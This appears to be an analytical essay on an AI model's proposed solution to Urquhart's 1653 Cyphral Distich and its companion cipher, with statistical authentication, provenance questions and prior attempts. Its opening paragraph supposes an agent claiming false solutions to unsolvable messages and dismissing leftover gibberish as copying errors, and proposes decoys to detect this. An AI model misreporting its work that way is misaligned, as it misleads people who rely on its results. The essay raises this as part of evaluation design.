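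Some of the messages should be random letters with no solution. An agent under pressure to succeed could stop at a wrong key that happens to produce its crib and dismiss the gibberish around it as copying errors. That would sound plausible because real messages, including MVUEH, contain such errors. Evaluators could count how often agents claim to have solved the unsolvable messages to judge how far to trust their other solutions.

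## The Cyphral Distich: a cipher the model chose for itself

GPT-6 Astra chose its Enigma message from a collection its operator had picked. About two weeks earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 had a wider choice when Geby Jaff of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked it to solve an unsolved cipher. It chose 64 numbers in a book that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart published in 1653. Jaff reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (2026) that the model had an answer after 44 minutes.

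### Two lines of 32 numbers

Urquhart's book proposes a universal language. It has 32 petitions near the end, which he called Proquiritations, followed by the Cyphral Distich, a couplet written as two lines of 32 numbers each. Most earlier solvers had looked for a table that turns each number into a letter or a word. Fable's proposed solution uses the petitions themselves as the key. To get the i-th letter of a line, you take the i-th number, count that many words into the i-th petition, and write down the first letter of the word you reach.

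The first line begins 5, 3, 27, 38 and the second begins 25, 15, 13, 6.

| Petition | Number in line 1 | First letter of that word | Number in line 2 | First letter of that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | O | 25 | M |
| 2 | 3 | G | 15 | A |
| 3 | 27 | O | 13 | K |
| 4 | 38 | D | 6 | E |

By the end of the petitions, the first line reads "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND". The second reads "MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF THIS LAND".

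The rule explains why counting how often each number occurs had not helped. The number 5 appears seven times and stands for six different letters. The apparent pattern 20, 20, 49, 20, 20 in the second line spells the UPREM of "supreme".

Fable relied on two clues in the book. The first is Urquhart's praise of the number 32. The second is a verse beside the cipher that promises readers their "own heart's wishes", while the petitions keep ending in a wish or a desire. The message also suits Urquhart, who had fought for Charles II. England was a republic in 1653, and he openly asks its "Supreme Authority" in *Logopandecteision* for help against his creditors, so he had good reason to hide a prayer for the king.

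### What Jaff did before the run

Jaff sent Fable no messages during the 44 minutes but had already influenced the run through the prompt. In it, Jaff told Fable to look up its own best results online, especially in mathematics, and said that a cipher should be easy by comparison. Jaff also asked for creative thinking, ruled out ciphers that already had solutions or could support many plausible answers, and steered Fable away from the hardest ones, such as the unsolved part of Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters.

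The encouragement is elicitation. It contains no idea about any cipher, but it may have affected how soon the model gave up. Jaff reports no run without it, so we can't tell whether it mattered. The two restrictions were a small part of the research, because choosing a problem includes judging which problems are within reach and which answers anyone could check. Fable did the rest of the choosing. It looked through various ciphers, dropped those on which it was making no progress, and noticed the clue almost as soon as it reached this one.

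It is unclear whether the 44 minutes include that search. Jaff's introduction describes the Distich as the task Fable was given, but a later passage describes it as Fable's own choice.

Jaff had also spent months trying to get other leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. Jaff credits Fable with noticing that the Distich was unusually tractable. The comparison doesn't show that Fable is better at breaking ciphers, because Jaff doesn't say whether any of the other models tried the Distich, and thinks they might have solved it, given how simple the clue is.

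We can't calculate a success rate from this result, because Jaff doesn't report how many models, ciphers and attempts came before it. Suppose a model can solve only one of the 50 unsolved ciphers on a list. If it looks at all of them and chooses that one, it will succeed in every run, even though it can solve only 2% of the list. Fable's notes mention a file on the status of famous ciphers. If that file records the ciphers Fable gave up on, publishing it would provide some of the data needed to calculate a success rate.

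Jaff credits persistence, and Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, writes that AI is good at "lots of searching and testing". But Fable spent only 44 minutes on this cipher. Its persistence was mostly in going through one candidate after another, and much of the persistence in the project overall was Jaff's. ScienceBlogs' *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017) had also already marked this candidate as promising. It rated the chances of breaking Urquhart's ciphers as "not too bad", although its reason, that they might use a small codebook, was wrong.

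### How to tell a solution from a coincidence

A solver with enough freedom can find a message in almost any text. Every third letter of GENERALIZATION spells NAZI, as Láng points out in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro describes a scholar who found it significant that three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets contain every letter of the name WRIOTHESLEY twice. The scholar then checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines about equally often. Shapiro recommends a test that uses arithmetic instead of taste.

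The test compares the redundancy of the recovered text with the freedom of the rule. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information. A letter of English carries far less, because its neighbors make it partly predictable, and Shapiro puts the figure at 1.17 bits. The difference, about 3.53 bits per letter, is redundancy. The freedom of the rule is the entropy of the key, H(K), which is log₂ of the number of keys if all are equally likely. Dividing one by the other gives the unicity distance:

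U = H(K) / 3.53.

At the unicity distance, U, a solver who tried every key would expect to find about one false solution in sensible English. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, or 88.4 bits, so U is about 25 letters. A shorter message could have several "solutions". Shapiro suggests that a message should perhaps be 50% longer than the unicity distance before anyone treats a claimed solution as authenticated.

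Nobody knows how many rules Fable could have tried on the Distich. It might have counted from the end of each petition, taken last letters or used pages instead of petitions. A generous allowance of a million rules comes to 20 bits. Fable also made one adjustment, counting the Latin phrase *hinc inde* as a single word. Allowing a one-word shift in either direction at any of the 64 positions adds 7 bits.

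| Freedom allowed | Bits | Unicity distance |
|---|---|---|
| One of a million fixed rules | 20 | 6 letters |
| The same, with one shifted position | 27 | 8 letters |
| A free choice among 12 words at every position | 229 | 65 letters |
| Any letter at every position | 301 | 85 letters |

The couplet has 64 letters, eight times the unicity distance in the second row. The figure of 3.53 bits per letter is somewhat too high here, because the first letters of English words are less varied than random letters and 17th-century spelling was loose. Even with 2.5 bits per letter and a trillion rules, the distance would be only about 19 letters.

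A claim like this would fail on the third row if Fable had been free to choose among a dozen nearby words for each letter, because it could then have found some sensible couplet in the petitions whatever the numbers were. The last row describes a proposed solution that a reader posted in 2023 under ScienceBlogs' *Revisited Thomas Urquhart's encrypted poems* (2019). It begins "take a bit of cheese, a little red wine" and comes with no rule. Its first verse has 64 letters, but any other text of that length would fit the Distich equally well.

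The arithmetic addresses only whether the match could be a coincidence, so someone still has to check that the words are where Fable's solution places them. In the Slovak news item *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, the reader kjfriedo reports reproducing all 64 letters from an 1834 edition. In the comments on Schneier on Security (2026), David Oranchak, who helped solve a Zodiac Killer cipher, links to a video in which he checks the solution and finds that it appears correct.

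The numbers also allow a small check without the book. If Urquhart usually took the first suitable word in a petition, common initials should have low numbers and rare ones high numbers. The couplet's three T's have the numbers 1, 1 and 5, while the highest number, 70, stands for a K. In four places both lines use the same letter from the same petition, and each time the second line has the higher number, as if he had moved on to a new word. Chance would produce that order one time in 16.

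### The longer companion cipher

Urquhart had published a similar puzzle, the Cyphral Octastich, a year earlier in *Ekskybalauron*, a defense of Scotland better known as *The Jewel*. The puzzle has 285 numbers, arranged in eight lines and a final group of ten that he called a Decagram. The book has 284 numbered pages. Fable's rule is to use the k-th number to pick a word on page k and take its first letter. The result is a royalist poem that begins "GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE" and ends with the Decagram, "AMEN, SO BE IT".

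This solution is less tidy. Nine letters in the fifth line make no sense, and from position 159 onward, every number refers to the page before the expected one. Of the 275 positions that Fable counts as readable, 231 fit exactly and 44 are off by one to three words. Subtracting the nine senseless letters from 285 leaves 276, so one position is unaccounted for. Fable attributes the 44 mismatches to causes such as hyphenated words, "&" signs and a Greek phrase missing from the digital text. These explanations are plausible, since any book cipher depends on how people count words, but a solver can nearly always find an explanation of this kind afterwards.

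We can use the same arithmetic to allow for the shifts even if we don't trust the explanations for them. Specifying which 44 of the 275 positions are off takes about 170 bits. Each can be off by up to three words in either direction, which adds 114 bits. With 20 bits for the rule and 8 for the place where the pages slip, the total is 312 bits. That gives a unicity distance of about 88 letters, or 133 with Shapiro's margin. The poem is about twice the larger figure, so it passes.

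It would have failed if Fable had needed the same leeway everywhere. Choosing among seven words at all 275 positions comes to 772 bits, or 219 letters, and the margin would raise that to 328 letters. The solution is convincing because of its 231 exact fits.

The book's length also helps explain the page slip. The book has 284 pages, and the cipher needs 285 letters at one letter per page, so Urquhart had to use some page twice. With the slip, the last number falls on the last page.

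The nine unreadable letters are CONERTHTO. Each of eight comes from the first word on the page that starts with that letter, which Fable takes as a sign that it read the text correctly. This is weak evidence against a misprint, because eight of the nine numbers are 5 or lower, and a word that close to the top of a page is usually the first with its initial. A commenter on Schneier's blog suggested that CONERTH was a family name. The Scots phrase "contrar to" ("contrary to") would match six of the nine letters and make sense before "this usurp'd authoritie". But changing three of the nine letters allows many other readings, and the passage is too short to decide among them.

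In the same comments, kjfriedo describes checking part of the solution against scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow. The nine letters matched, so an error in the digital text would not explain them. The page numbers had no gap, so a missing page can't explain the slip either. The letters after the slip also fit, although one depends on how to count a word broken across two lines. By this account, nobody had yet checked all 285 positions against a physical copy, and no one else has confirmed the Glasgow findings.

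### Copies that lack the cipher

The main challenge to the Distich came from readers who looked for it in the 1653 book and didn't find it. A commenter on Schneier's blog quoted a then-unsourced Wikipedia passage saying that the British Library's copy ends without any cipher. The standard digital text of Urquhart's *Logopandecteision* is based on that copy, according to the Oxford Text Archive's catalog. Anyone who searched that text could reasonably have concluded that Fable, or Jaff, had made the cipher up.

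In reply, kjfriedo named another 1653 copy, in the National Library of Scotland, that has the complete Distich, and added that a library in New Zealand describes the final section of its copy as typeset differently. Printers of the time did change books partway through a print run, so copies with and without the cipher could both be genuine. Oranchak wrote in November that he had traced the Distich only as far back as the 1834 edition, and the companion only to one from 1983. A photograph of the Scottish copy would settle whether the Distich dates back to 1653.

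None of this affects whether the rule works. The numbers would still spell out the couplet if a later editor had added them, but the prayer would not be Urquhart's.

### Whether someone solved it earlier

A correspondent posed the Distich as an open problem in the journal *Notes and Queries* in 1899, and ScienceBlogs still listed both ciphers as unsolved in 2019. In the comments there, one reader used the numbers to pick letters from a Latin motto printed below the cipher and got ARS TENET, which looks like Latin, but the text soon stopped making sense. Others spent weeks trying to make this reading work.

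The clue that Jaff says everyone missed is in the same comments. In August 2019 a Dutch reader who signed as davidsch cited Urquhart's remark that no number is like 32, but took it as a hint that the method changed after 32 numbers. Fable's notes on the companion cipher list this page as a source. If Fable had read the page before solving the Distich, it could have found the clue, but not the rule.

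The comments on the companion were less useful, partly because ScienceBlogs had printed only 272 of its 285 numbers. Comparison with Fable's poem shows that the missing numbers belong to lines 2 and 6, so anyone who tried the right rule could still have read the whole first line.

In December 2019 davidsch wrote that he was halfway through the companion and would publish his attempt and solutions in an upcoming book. He may be D.P.J.A. Scheers, whose book on ciphers, shorthand and universal languages came out in March 2021, according to Cryptiana's *A New Book on Shorthand, Ciphers, and Universal Language* (2021). Scheers's book is the most likely place to find an earlier solution. It probably doesn't contain a correct one for the Distich, because kjfriedo cites the book for its photographs of the Scottish copy and still credits the solution to Fable.
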